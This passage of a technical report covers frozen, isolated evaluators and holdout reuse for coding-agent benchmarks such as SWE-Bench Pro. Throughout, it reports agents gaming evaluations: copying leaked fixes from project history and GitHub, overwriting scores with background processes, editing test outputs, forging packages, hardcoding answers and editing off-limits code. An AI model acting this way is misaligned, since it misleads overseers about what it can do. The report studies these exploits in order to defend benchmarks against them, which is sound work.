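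The task description should state how far each requirement extends, so that disputes about scope are settled before the search. AuraForge found 14 false rejections that depended on the scope of a security requirement, such as whether a patch also had to fix a related bug that the security report did not name. Both human-written and generated tests had this problem.

For its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had reviewers form their own judgement before reading the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further investigation. Wu and colleagues recommend recording each decision, along with the input that exposed the difference, the relevant requirement, the reviewers' confidence and any disagreement.

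If a test proves unfair, the operator should correct or remove it and rescore every system. Reviewers should examine some of the patches that passed as well as those that failed. If they reviewed only the failures, every correction would raise a score, which would bias the result.

Results should include the number of undecided patches, since these can change the conclusion. Wang and colleagues estimate that 11 per cent of the 877 patches were incorrect. They assume that the 77 inspected patches are typical of all 260 that behaved differently, add the 23 that only the developers' tests caught, and count every undecided patch as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give 31 per cent.

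## Freezing and isolating the evaluator

Even a fair and thorough hidden suite can produce a false score if the evaluator changes during the evaluation, the repair system tampers with it, or the system looks up the answers. Each problem needs its own protection. Freezing keeps the evaluator unchanged from the start of the search to the last verdict. Isolation prevents the repair system from reading or altering the evaluator. Secrecy ensures that the system does not know the answers, whether from the evaluator or any other source.

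An evaluator can have some of these properties without the others. A copy of a published test suite on a locked server is frozen and isolated but not secret, because a model may have seen the suite in training. A hidden suite that its author keeps revising is secret but not frozen. The original SWE-Bench Pro had fixed, hidden tests, but it graded each patch in the environment where the agent had just worked. That environment also contained the project's later history, including the fix. In this report, a "frozen evaluator" is fixed and protected against alteration, but not necessarily secret.

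### What to fix before the search

An operator has to freeze more than the tests. Most of the examples in this table come from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, in which Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. The software-version example comes from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an undated study by the company Cursor, and the random-seed example comes from Rajan.

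| Part | What to fix | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and expected outputs | The exact files, and a list of every test that must report a result | Some tasks listed a whole test file, so one unreliable test could fail a correct patch |
| Scripts | The commands that run the tests, the program that reads the results, and the rule for a pass | A script dropped failures and credited tests to the wrong file |
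| Software versions | The operating system, the compiler and every library | The environment included a copy of the program that already had the fix, so an agent inferred that a solution existed |
| Random seeds | The seeds for generated inputs | A submitted program regenerated the evaluator's secret text from its fixed seed |
| Machine resources | Memory, processors and the number of tests that run at once | The test runner started up to 128 parallel workers and crashed before running any test |
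| Time limits | Separate limits for the search, the build and the tests | Scripts ran a whole project's tests instead of the relevant ones and timed out |

If the evaluator generates new inputs for each grading run, the operator should freeze the generator, record the seeds, keep them secret, and use the same seeds for every system in a comparison.

The easiest way to freeze all this is to store the complete software environment as one file and record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Checking the hash before each grading run reveals both accidental edits and tampering.

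### Memory limits can change the score

An agent installs packages, runs tests and starts other programs while it works, so its score depends partly on the machine. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, under six resource settings. The strictest setting killed a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

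Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources cut the rate of infrastructure errors from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent, but the score changed by no more than chance could explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limit further cut errors by only 1.6 points but increased the score by almost 4, because the agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit.

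The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. With five times the memory, the score on 227 tasks rose by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the machine stops the task. The gap should be wide enough to absorb brief peaks in memory use, but not so wide that it changes the score by more than chance. Until evaluators report and match these settings, Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 points between systems. It also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, though it did not measure this formally. Perhaps the model's servers respond more slowly when busy. Operators can reduce this problem by alternating between the systems they are comparing instead of running one after the other.

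### Grading a patch in a clean environment

The procedure below draws mainly on *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks. Its developers assumed that submitted code might be hostile, and attacked their own evaluators to find weaknesses.

1. **Give the system a clean working copy.** It should contain the source code as it stood before the fix, without later history or hidden tests. In 56 of the 69 tasks, the agent's only network connection is to its language model.
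2. **Stop everything the system has started, then save its source changes as a patch.** In an early version of one task, a program left running in the background overwrote the score with a pass. The operator should save the changes with trusted settings, because an agent can alter the project's own settings to hide an edit.
3. **Apply the patch to a fresh copy of the environment.** Restore the frozen test files, and remove any added files that clash with them.
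4. **Rebuild the program from source.** Discard compiled programs, stored results and downloaded packages from the working copy. Dan and colleagues found that some agents that could not download a fix forged or altered a software package instead, which did not show up in their source changes.
5. **Run the program under an account with few permissions.** The patched program is the agent's code, so even in a clean environment it must not be able to read the expected outputs or write the score. Before Zeng and colleagues restricted access to the expected outputs, a program that simply read them passed 62 of 133 test cases in one task.
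6. **Compare the results with the frozen list of tests.** Skipped tests, timeouts, failed builds and missing results all count as failures.
7. **Keep the patch, the raw output and the evaluator's version number.** The operator will need them if the evaluator turns out to be wrong.

This procedure also protects honest systems. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, compiled files left over from an agent's work could make the evaluator run the old code instead of the correct patch. In 44 runs, agents edited stored test outputs, which prevented the evaluator from installing the hidden tests.

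Some evaluators work in the agent's own environment. Heiner, Niebres and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, use a language model to grade agents' work against written criteria, and the grader inspects and runs the code where the agent left it. To compensate, they copy the criteria in only after the agent has finished, stop leftover processes, ignore any instructions the agent has left for the grader, check the grader program's hash, and flag signs of tampering, such as altered system software. A fresh environment would make several of these safeguards unnecessary.

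In *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), several agents search for better programs. The system keeps the grading code in a private folder that the agents cannot access and runs it as a separate process with a default time limit of 300 seconds. The evaluator is isolated, but its tests still count as visible because the agents can submit programs and see their scores as often as they like.

#### Timeouts and missing results

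If missing results did not count as failures, a system could raise its score by preventing a difficult test from running. Zeng and colleagues give no credit if the build fails, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or if grading exceeds its time limit.

Qu and colleagues record a timeout as an empty score. This works while the search is choosing the best program, since a program with an empty score cannot be chosen. But it can make averages misleading, because many software tools leave out empty values.

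Heiner and colleagues discard and rerun attempts that reach their five-hour limit or end in an error. If no rerun gives a valid grade, they leave the attempt out of the pass rate. Suppose a system passes 50 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and repeatedly times out on 20. Its pass rate is 50 per cent if timeouts count as failures and 62.5 per cent if the evaluator leaves them out. Rerunning makes sense after a power cut or a server fault, but not if the system is too slow. The operator should decide before the search which faults justify a rerun, and apply the same rule to every system.

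Counting missing test results as failures is fair only if a correct patch can produce all of them. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the evaluator skipped a required test because a library was missing, then counted the skipped test as a failure, so no patch could pass. Dan and colleagues removed such tasks and checked that, on each of the 642 remaining tasks, the reference fix passes and an empty patch fails.

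The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another useful check, looking for identical or very similar patches that received different grades. If identical patches get different grades, something in the evaluator is still varying.

### What happens when answers are within reach

A clean grading environment does not prevent a system from copying a published fix, because the system submits the copied fix as an ordinary patch. Several studies have measured how scores change when agents lose access to the answers.

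Jain ran agents on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. For the closed setting, Jain replaced each project's history with a single starting version and blocked the internet except for sites that supply software packages. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (Zheng, Shang and colleagues, 2026), the corrected benchmark mentioned in the previous section, tested seven models, and a summary of the paper gives scores for two of them. The paper's closed setting removed the history, hid test files and identifying details, and blocked code-hosting sites.

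| Source | Benchmark | Model | Open access (%) | Closed access (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 | −14.1 |
| | | Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | −20.7 |
| | SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 | −9.1 |
| | | Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | −7.5 |
| | | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 | −0.3 |
| *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* | SWE-Bench Pro | GLM-5.2 | 78.8 | 57.3 | −21.5 |
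| | | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.0 | 49.1 | −0.9 |

*The Claude models ran at their highest reasoning setting. Changes use unrounded scores where available.*

Open access can change models' rankings as well as their scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, scored about 3 points above Claude Opus 4.6 with open access and more than 4 points below it with closed access.

GLM-5.2's score fell by 21.5 points, but the summary reports that 186 of its passes became failures and 15 failures became passes, which would be a drop of 23.4 points on 731 tasks. The counts and the scores may come from different sets of runs, but both show a large drop.

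Counting copied answers can overstate how much leakage inflates a score, because a model may copy the fix for a task it could have solved anyway. Jain used a language model to review the attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and it judged that 63 per cent of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. That is about 55 per cent of all tasks, yet closing access to the fixes lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the published answer. Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied the published fix on 351 tasks that it solved, and that it still solved 237 of them after they blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. Rerunning the tasks with access closed is therefore a better way to measure the inflation than subtracting every copied answer.

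Part of each drop may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. Closed access does not remove answers that a model memorised in training, so the lower scores can still be too high.

#### A sudden rise in the score

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, discovered the problem during training. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the SWE-Bench Pro score of their Laguna M.1 model jumped by 20 per cent over a weekend, to about 64 per cent. That would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped in the same way.

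The agent had found the fixes in the projects' histories. After Poolside removed the later history, agents looked for the projects on GitHub. When Poolside blocked GitHub, they searched web archives, other code-hosting sites and package libraries, although not every search succeeded. Telling the agent not to copy solutions reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

Adams and colleagues do not report the same model's score after the fix, so the size of the inflation is unknown. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that all its published scores come from environments without the leaked history, and that a review of those runs found no significant reward hacking.

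#### Closing the routes

Deleting the answers from the agent's environment is safer than hiding them there. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes moving each project's history to a hidden folder and restoring it for grading. The folder stays in the agent's environment, so the agent might find it by searching the disk thoroughly. The Center also blocks a list of GitHub addresses, and warns that its fixes may not be complete.

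Blocking all network access except what the agent needs is also safer than blocking a list of forbidden sites. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the language model and switch off any web search tools that run outside the agent's environment. When the network was open, 32 of 642 attempts by Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites, and 25 downloaded the task's own project. If a task needs software packages, the operator can install them beforehand. Jain's closed setting still allowed access to package sites, where Poolside's agents had looked for fixes, so some answers may have remained available.

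After blocking an exploit, the operator should run new attempts as well as replaying the old exploit, because a capable agent may find another way in. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) recommends this after an audit of 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passes that broke the rules rose from 24 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 per cent for Claude Fable 5 on the same tasks, then fell to 11 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0 for GPT-6 Astra. Access conditions differed between models, so these figures cannot be used to rank the models by honesty, but they do show that results from one model are a poor guide to how the next will behave.

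These precautions do not make a weak test stronger. After all the repairs, Rajan examined 100 of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 and found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of them. One patch contained a table of the 16 queries the tests used.

### Freezing also preserves mistakes

Any flaw in a frozen evaluator affects the scoring of every patch, so a search has many chances to find it. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research system with strong isolation. Its agents cannot write to the part of the system that holds the scoring programs and hidden data. Each solution runs in a separate environment for scoring, and the system ignores the agents' own accounts of their results.

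The agents still exploited lenient scoring rules four times, usually within one round of the search. Ganesan admits that two of the evaluators remained exploitable for a full round before he fixed them. In one task, agents had to build a neural network that adds numbers with as few adjustable parameters as possible. One agent reported a single parameter, but a stricter count gave five because the agent had written four others into the code as constants. Across all tasks, 39 runs beat their starting solution, and eight of those owed some or all of their gain to scoring rules that Ganesan later corrected.

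Another mistake passed all of the system's automatic checks. When an agent wrote both the task and its evaluator, better solutions received lower scores. The checks tested whether the evaluator accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked a good solution above a poor one. An operator who uses a numerical score should add checks with pairs of solutions where one is known to be better.

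#### An unchecked output size

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a missing check. A language model stores data about the text it has read in a cache, which can take up a lot of memory. Poudel and colleagues used a search to evolve programs that choose which entries to keep. In one comparison, each program had to discard 88 per cent of the cache while preserving as much accuracy as possible.

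Two of four search runs produced programs that scored 95.6, close to the full cache's 95.7. Both programs sorted the entries but left out the step that selects the best ones, so they returned the entire cache. The evaluator measured accuracy without checking how many entries a program kept.

Poudel and colleagues added the check, restored the missing step in both programs and retested them. The programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. The two runs that had not used the exploit had scored 28.9 and 20.6, so one of the apparent winners actually ranked third out of four.

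The same omission appeared in a longer run. After 1,073 steps, the best program scored 90.7 and did discard entries. By step 1,264, a program that kept everything had replaced it, scoring 95.6. The model had edited code that comments marked as off limits, but the search software did not enforce the comments. Poudel and colleagues reported the earlier program instead.

#### Rescore every candidate

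When an operator corrects an evaluator, rescoring only the suspicious winner is not enough. The best genuine candidate may be one that the search rejected, as in that longer run. The operator should therefore:

1. Stop the evaluation and give the corrected evaluator a new version number.
2. Test it on the patch that exposed the mistake, the reference fix and the valid alternatives from the previous section.
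3. Rescore every saved candidate from every system, including those that failed before.
4. Repeat any search that used the faulty score, if the budget allows. Rescoring cannot recover good patches that the search never tried because it was following the wrong score.
5. Report the correction, and do not compare scores from different versions.

Ganesan's system saves the raw results of a resource-intensive evaluation and recalculates the score from them when the formula changes. This can correct a mistake in the calculation without another run. If the evaluator failed to measure something, such as the number of cache entries, the operator has to run the candidates again.

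### A theorem about automatic evaluators

No automatic evaluator can judge every possible program correctly, however much it is corrected. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a gate, a procedure that decides whether a proposed program *q* should replace a current program *p*. The gate *V*(*p*, *q*) must always finish and return 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". The programs can be arbitrary and may run forever.

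In the simplest version, a program is good if it outputs 1 on input 0, and bad otherwise. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts every improvement. The theorem is that no gate can be both sound and complete.

The proof starts with a program *p* that outputs 0, so it is bad. It then constructs a program *q* that contains a copy of the gate, runs it on *p* and *q*, and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

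*q*(0) = 0 if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1

*q*(0) = 1 if *V*(*p*, *q*) = 0

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

Moser and colleagues show that random decisions do not help, because even a randomized gate that always finishes cannot keep its chance of error to one third or less on every pair of programs. Hiding the gate does not eliminate *q*, which exists whether or not anyone knows enough to write it, but isolation and secrecy make such a program much harder to find in practice.

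The theorem does not establish how often a gate will be wrong. A gate can also have one guarantee without the other, since rejecting everything makes it sound and accepting everything makes it complete. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is close to Rice's theorem (1953). The newer theorem adds little for test suites, whose limits are already clear, but it also applies to automatic reviewers and program analysers.

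Both guarantees hold again if the gate judges only a finite number of proposals by their behaviour within a fixed number of steps, because it can run each one for that many steps and compare the results. But the guarantees cover only this limited score, not the program's full behaviour. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the limited score and lower the true one. Similarly, a system that repeatedly repairs a program under one frozen evaluator could pass more tests after each repair while the program gets worse.

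## Limiting how often the hidden set is consulted

A frozen, isolated and secret evaluator can still give inflated scores if the operator consults it too often. Suppose a team changes its repair agent's prompt, runs the agent on the hidden tasks, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. Nobody reads the tests, but every decision to keep a change depends on the agent's score on these particular tasks, so after enough rounds the team has fitted the agent to the hidden set.

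Luck alone can inflate the best score when many versions of an agent are tested on the hidden set. If 20 equally good versions each have an even chance of resolving any of 500 tasks, their scores will vary with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, and the best will score about 4 points above its true rate on average.

The effect can be much larger when each step builds on earlier results. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label. Half the records were used for training and half as the holdout. A simulated analyst kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on the holdout, although no classifier could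 have a true accuracy above 50 per cent.

Someone who sees only total scores can still overfit to a hidden set by submitting repeatedly. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) submitted random lists of yes/no answers to a simulated competition, kept the lists that scored above 50%, and combined them by taking the majority answer for each item. The combined list did much better than chance on the 4,000 answers used for the leaderboard, but no better than chance on 8,000 others.

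An even simpler route in program repair is for an operator to change the patch for one task and leave the others alone. If the number of tasks passed rises by one, the new patch passed.

### How the margin of error grows

Suppose the hidden set has *n* tasks drawn independently at random from the kind of task the operator cares about. A candidate's true score is the share of all such tasks it would resolve. For one candidate chosen without looking at the hidden set, the chance that the observed score differs from the true score by more than *ε* is at most 2e<sup>−2*ε*²*n*</sup> (Hoeffding's inequality).

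For *k* candidates fixed in advance, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability *d* and solving for *ε* shows that, with probability 1 − *d*, all *k* observed scores lie within

√( ln(2*k*/*d*) / (2*n*) )

of the true ones. With 500 tasks, 1,000 candidates and *d* = 0.05, that is about 10 points. A single candidate would have a margin of about 6 points, so testing many candidates costs little if the operator fixes them all beforehand.

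The formula fails when results guide the next attempt, because nobody can list the candidates in advance. Dwork and colleagues get around this by counting every candidate that could have arisen. If each round returns one bit, such as "better" or "not better", there is one possible first candidate, two possible second ones, four possible third ones, and so on. Over *k* rounds that makes fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> candidates. Putting 2<sup>*k*</sup> in place of *k* in the formula gives

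√( (*k* ln 2 + ln(2/*d*)) / (2*n*) )

For 20 rounds on 500 tasks, the margin is about 13 points.

| Candidates | Margin if all are fixed in advance (points) | Margin if each depends on earlier one-bit replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 27.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 83.5 |

*For 500 independent tasks and d = 0.05.*

More detailed feedback widens the margin faster. An exact score on 500 tasks has 501 possible values, or about 9 bits, so 20 rounds of exact scores have a margin of about 36 points instead of 13. A list of which tasks passed contains 500 bits, and one such list raises the margin to 59 points.

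These margins are worst-case limits, and *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) points out that studies of real benchmarks often find less overfitting than the theory allows. Most people don't attack their own test set, but a search told only to raise the score behaves more like an attacker. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) gave Claude-based research agents access to a validation set and told them to maximise the result at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the holdout result.

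### Count tasks, not tests

The *n* in these formulas is the number of tasks, not tests, because all the tests in a task run the same patch and tend to fail together if it misses the fault or does not compile. Suppose 500 tasks have 50 tests each, giving 25,000 results. If all the tests in a task always pass or fail together, those results provide as much information as 500 independent results. If the correlation between tests in the same task is 0.5, they provide as much as about 980.

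SpecBench, for example, has 2,783 hidden tests but only 30 tasks. Treating every test as independent would give a margin of 2.6 points for one agent's score, while treating only the tasks as independent would give 25 points. Results on tasks from the same project can also be correlated, since an agent that misunderstands the project's code may fail several of them.

The tests count separately if the question is how one finished program behaves and the operator draws its test inputs at random. The result then applies only to that program.

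### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure, Thresholdout, that answers many questions about a holdout while revealing little about it. Applied to repair systems, it would work like this:

1. The operator chooses a threshold, an amount of random noise and a budget of *B* corrections.
2. For each new version of the system, the procedure compares the average score on the visible tasks with the average on the hidden ones.
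3. If the two differ by less than the threshold, with some noise added, it returns the visible score. The operator learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one correction from the budget.
5. Once the budget has run out, it stops answering.

If the hidden set is large enough, the procedure guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true score until the operator has submitted *B* versions that overfit the visible tasks. The required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the procedure can answer a huge number of questions if few of them reveal overfitting.

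The guarantee is mostly unattainable for program repair. With 20 questions, a tolerance of 10 points, 95 per cent confidence and a budget of one correction, the theorem requires about 1.1 million hidden tasks. Dwork and colleagues did not intend its constants for direct use. In their experiment they used less noise than the proof requires, and with 10,000 holdout records the procedure still prevented overfitting to random data. An agent tuned heavily on its visible tasks will also often score much worse on the hidden ones, so it would soon use up the corrections.

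Their other procedure, SparseValidate, is easier to adapt. It answers yes/no questions and stops after a set number of "yes" replies. This limit helps because it greatly reduces the number of possible reply sequences over many rounds. With 500 tasks and 100 rounds, the margin is 27 points with no limit on "yes" replies, but about 14 if at most three are allowed.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine learning competitions, where participants submit repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. The Ladder shows a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if the score beats the participant's previous best by more than that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best. Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of 0.05 the displayed score can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions there are.

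The Ladder guarantees accuracy only for the best candidate so far and does not estimate the scores of the losing candidates. With high probability, the displayed score differs from the best candidate's true score by at most an amount proportional to (log(*kn*)/*n*)<sup>1/3</sup> for *k* submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard that shows every score precisely, the random-answer attack can produce an error proportional to √(*k*/*n*), which grows much faster with *k*.

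This theorem is also weak for small benchmarks. For 20 submissions and 500 tasks, its error bound is about 40 points even with a well-chosen margin. The one-bit rule has a tighter bound at that size, 13 points, because the Ladder also releases scores.

A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the task-by-task difference between the new candidate and the best one. Suppose a new version of an agent resolves 35 tasks that the old one failed and fails 25 that the old one resolved. On 500 tasks, the new version is 2 points better, with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the Ladder releases the new score. Two equally good versions would produce a gain this large about one time in ten, so the rule is lenient. Blum and Hardt call it mainly heuristic, and the theorem does not apply to it.

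They first tested this version with the random-answer attack. Its scores stayed close to the true values, while the ordinary leaderboard's drifted away. They then ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, where it produced nearly the same ranking as the original leaderboard. That competition had little overfitting, so the second test shows that the Ladder does little harm but not whether it prevents overfitting in practice.

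The Ladder can also fail if one participant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the hidden set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts for the guarantee to hold. A company has the same problem if its teams each have their own Ladder on the same tasks and share what they learn.

### Optimised scores and held-out scores in 2026

Coding agents now run this kind of loop by themselves. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran a person has recited, using an imperfect automatic transcript. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better, and a blank program scores 2. Each agent had three runs, with a limit of one hour or 30 experiments.

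In the first study, the agents optimised the score on all 258 recordings, and the failure reports showed the expected verses. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But each of Codex's programs contained 19 to 41 hardcoded verse numbers, and Claude Code's contained none.

For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues froze a 60/40 split, with 151 recordings to optimise on and 107 held out. They also removed the expected verses from the failure reports, told the agents about the split and isolated the runs from one another. Before starting, they wrote down three hypotheses: Codex would have a much larger gap between its optimised and held-out scores, the difference between the agents would shrink or reverse on the held-out recordings, and both agents would still do far better than a blank program.

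| Run | Optimised score | Held-out score | Held-out score without errors on non-recitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Askarbekuly and colleagues count the first hypothesis as confirmed because the average gap was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code. But most of Codex's gap comes from one misclassified recording. The held-out set had only two recordings that were not recitations, and a Codex program mistook one of them for a recitation, which added 0.5 to its score. Without that error, Codex's average gap is 0.065, close to Claude Code's.

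The second hypothesis was partly right. Codex lost its large lead on the full held-out score but still did better on the recitations alone, averaging 0.085 against Claude Code's 0.121. A large gap therefore did not mean a worse program. The third hypothesis held for all six runs.

No program in the second study contained hardcoded verse numbers. The study changed four things at once, so it cannot show how much of this was due to the split.

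Afterwards, Askarbekuly and colleagues chose a program for their live service by comparing held-out scores, as they acknowledge. Its score of 0.079 is the lowest of 12, including six from later runs with other agents, so it is probably slightly better than the program would score on new recordings. A third set of recordings would have given an unbiased estimate.

#### Evolving the code around the model

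A harness is everything around an agent's language model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control code. In harness evolution, an agent repeatedly rewrites a harness in response to test results. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for searching for a harness and reporting its results on the same tasks. They split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing a harness and 34 for the final test.

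| Model | Initial harness (%) | Evolved harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 53.0 |
| Average | 63.2 | 63.2 |

*Share of the 34 final tasks solved, averaged over two runs.*

Wang, Zhu and colleagues may be right to conclude that the evolved harnesses overfitted, but the evidence is thin. When they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, the average single-attempt score rose by only 2.1 points, from 67.6 to 69.7 per cent. Each of the 34 tasks in the final test is worth almost 3 points, so that test could easily miss a real gain of 2.1 points.

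The result more clearly shows the risk of allowing extra attempts. On the full set, making five attempts with the initial harness and using the tests to pick a successful one raised the score to 82.0 per cent. Repeated access to the tests raised the score far more than a better harness did.

They did find large gains from harness changes in long games, including a gain of about 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unexplained rules. There, the agent adapted its harness to each game and received the score for that same game, so these gains do not show that a harness will transfer to new tasks.

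#### Agents that improve other agents

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest comparison of the three. Five coding agents each tried to improve a working starter agent on five benchmarks, for a total of 25 runs. They could submit up to five versions and saw results on 10 to 50 development cases. The version with the highest development score then went to a final test on 25 to 100 held-out cases from the same benchmark.

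The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. In nine runs, a development gain came with a held-out loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gained 59.4 points on the development cases of PinchBench, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks, and lost 15.1 on the held-out ones. The average held-out gain depends on a single benchmark, BrowseComp, and the other 20 runs lost an average of 1.8 points on held-out cases.

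There seem to be two causes. In 14 of the 25 runs, the agents had written code specific to the kinds of case they could see. Chance also affected which version was chosen. In 19 runs, the winner solved at most one more development case than the runner-up, and eight of those were ties. Five submissions are enough to overfit when the development set is this small and the feedback is detailed.

Individual runs are hard to interpret because the scores are noisy. Scores from repeated tests of the same unmodified PinchBench starter had a standard deviation of 20.8 points. Only five of the 25 final versions differed significantly from their starters by a simple test.

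### A scheme with three sets

An operator who keeps developing a repair system needs one set of tasks to learn from, one to choose between versions and one to measure the result. In all three, the repair system sees each task's visible tests as usual while it searches for a patch. The difference is in what the operator, or an agent improving the system, learns afterwards. An operator with 1,000 past faults could divide them like this:

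| Set | Tasks | Feedback | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 200 | Everything, including which hidden tests failed | None |
| Selection | 300 | Whether a new version beats the best so far by a set margin | 14 queries |
| Final | 500 | Full results | One evaluation, after all development ends |

Faults from the same project should go in the same set. With only 100 faults, three sets would be too small to be useful, so it is better to compare versions on the visible tasks and keep the rest for the final evaluation.

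**Set the query limit from the formula.** Solving the one-bit formula for the number of rounds gives

*k* = (2*nε*² − ln(2/*d*)) / ln 2

With 300 tasks, a tolerance of 15 points and *d* = 0.05, this allows 14 queries. A tolerance of 10 points allows only three. The count has to include every query by anyone working on the system and carry over between runs, because agents can store information from one run for use in later ones. In Askarbekuly and colleagues' study, Claude Code twice saved unrequested notes for future runs in its long-term memory.

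The selection set should return only "better" or "not better", with a margin of perhaps two standard errors of the task-by-task difference. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* describes a system, REUSE, that also returns only its decisions and divides the permitted chance of error among all possible series of decisions. An operator who needs to know why a version failed should investigate on the visible tasks. Once someone has examined a selection task, it belongs in the visible set.

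Some evaluations let an agent consult the hidden tests more than once. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) lets an agent submit three programs per problem and returns the number of hidden tests passed, out of six. The result therefore measures success within three tries with feedback.

The operator can also use the selection set to compare several time budgets or search methods. If the operator fixes all the options beforehand and looks at the results together, the first formula applies, and the comparison reduces the set's reliability much less than the same number of successive queries would.

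The operator uses the final set only once, after freezing the system, the evaluator and the rule for success. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which searches for ways to make agents use fewer tokens, follows this rule with a benchmark that it keeps out of the search. If a candidate fails on that benchmark, the search rejects it without trying to improve it. Comparing five finished systems in one final evaluation is still safe, since with 500 tasks it widens the margin of error only from 6.1 to 7.3 points.

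**The final set should have a retirement date fixed in advance.** It becomes less reliable even if the operator uses it only once per release, because each release builds on what the team learned from the last. The tasks may also leak into the training data of new models. Six months is a reasonable starting point, but the operator should retire the set earlier if anyone publishes its contents or changes the system in response to its results. The retired tasks can then become the new selection set, the old selection tasks can join the visible set, and recently repaired faults that nobody has used for development can form the new final set.

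## Checks to run beside hidden tests

If a repaired leap-year function fails a hidden test on 2100, the test does not show why. The repair system may have special-cased the visible years or made a mistake about century years. Passing every hidden test does not rule out a copied reference fix or code that no maintainer would want in the project. Other checks can help distinguish these cases, but they can also be wrong.

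### Held-out tests, file checks and a judge compared

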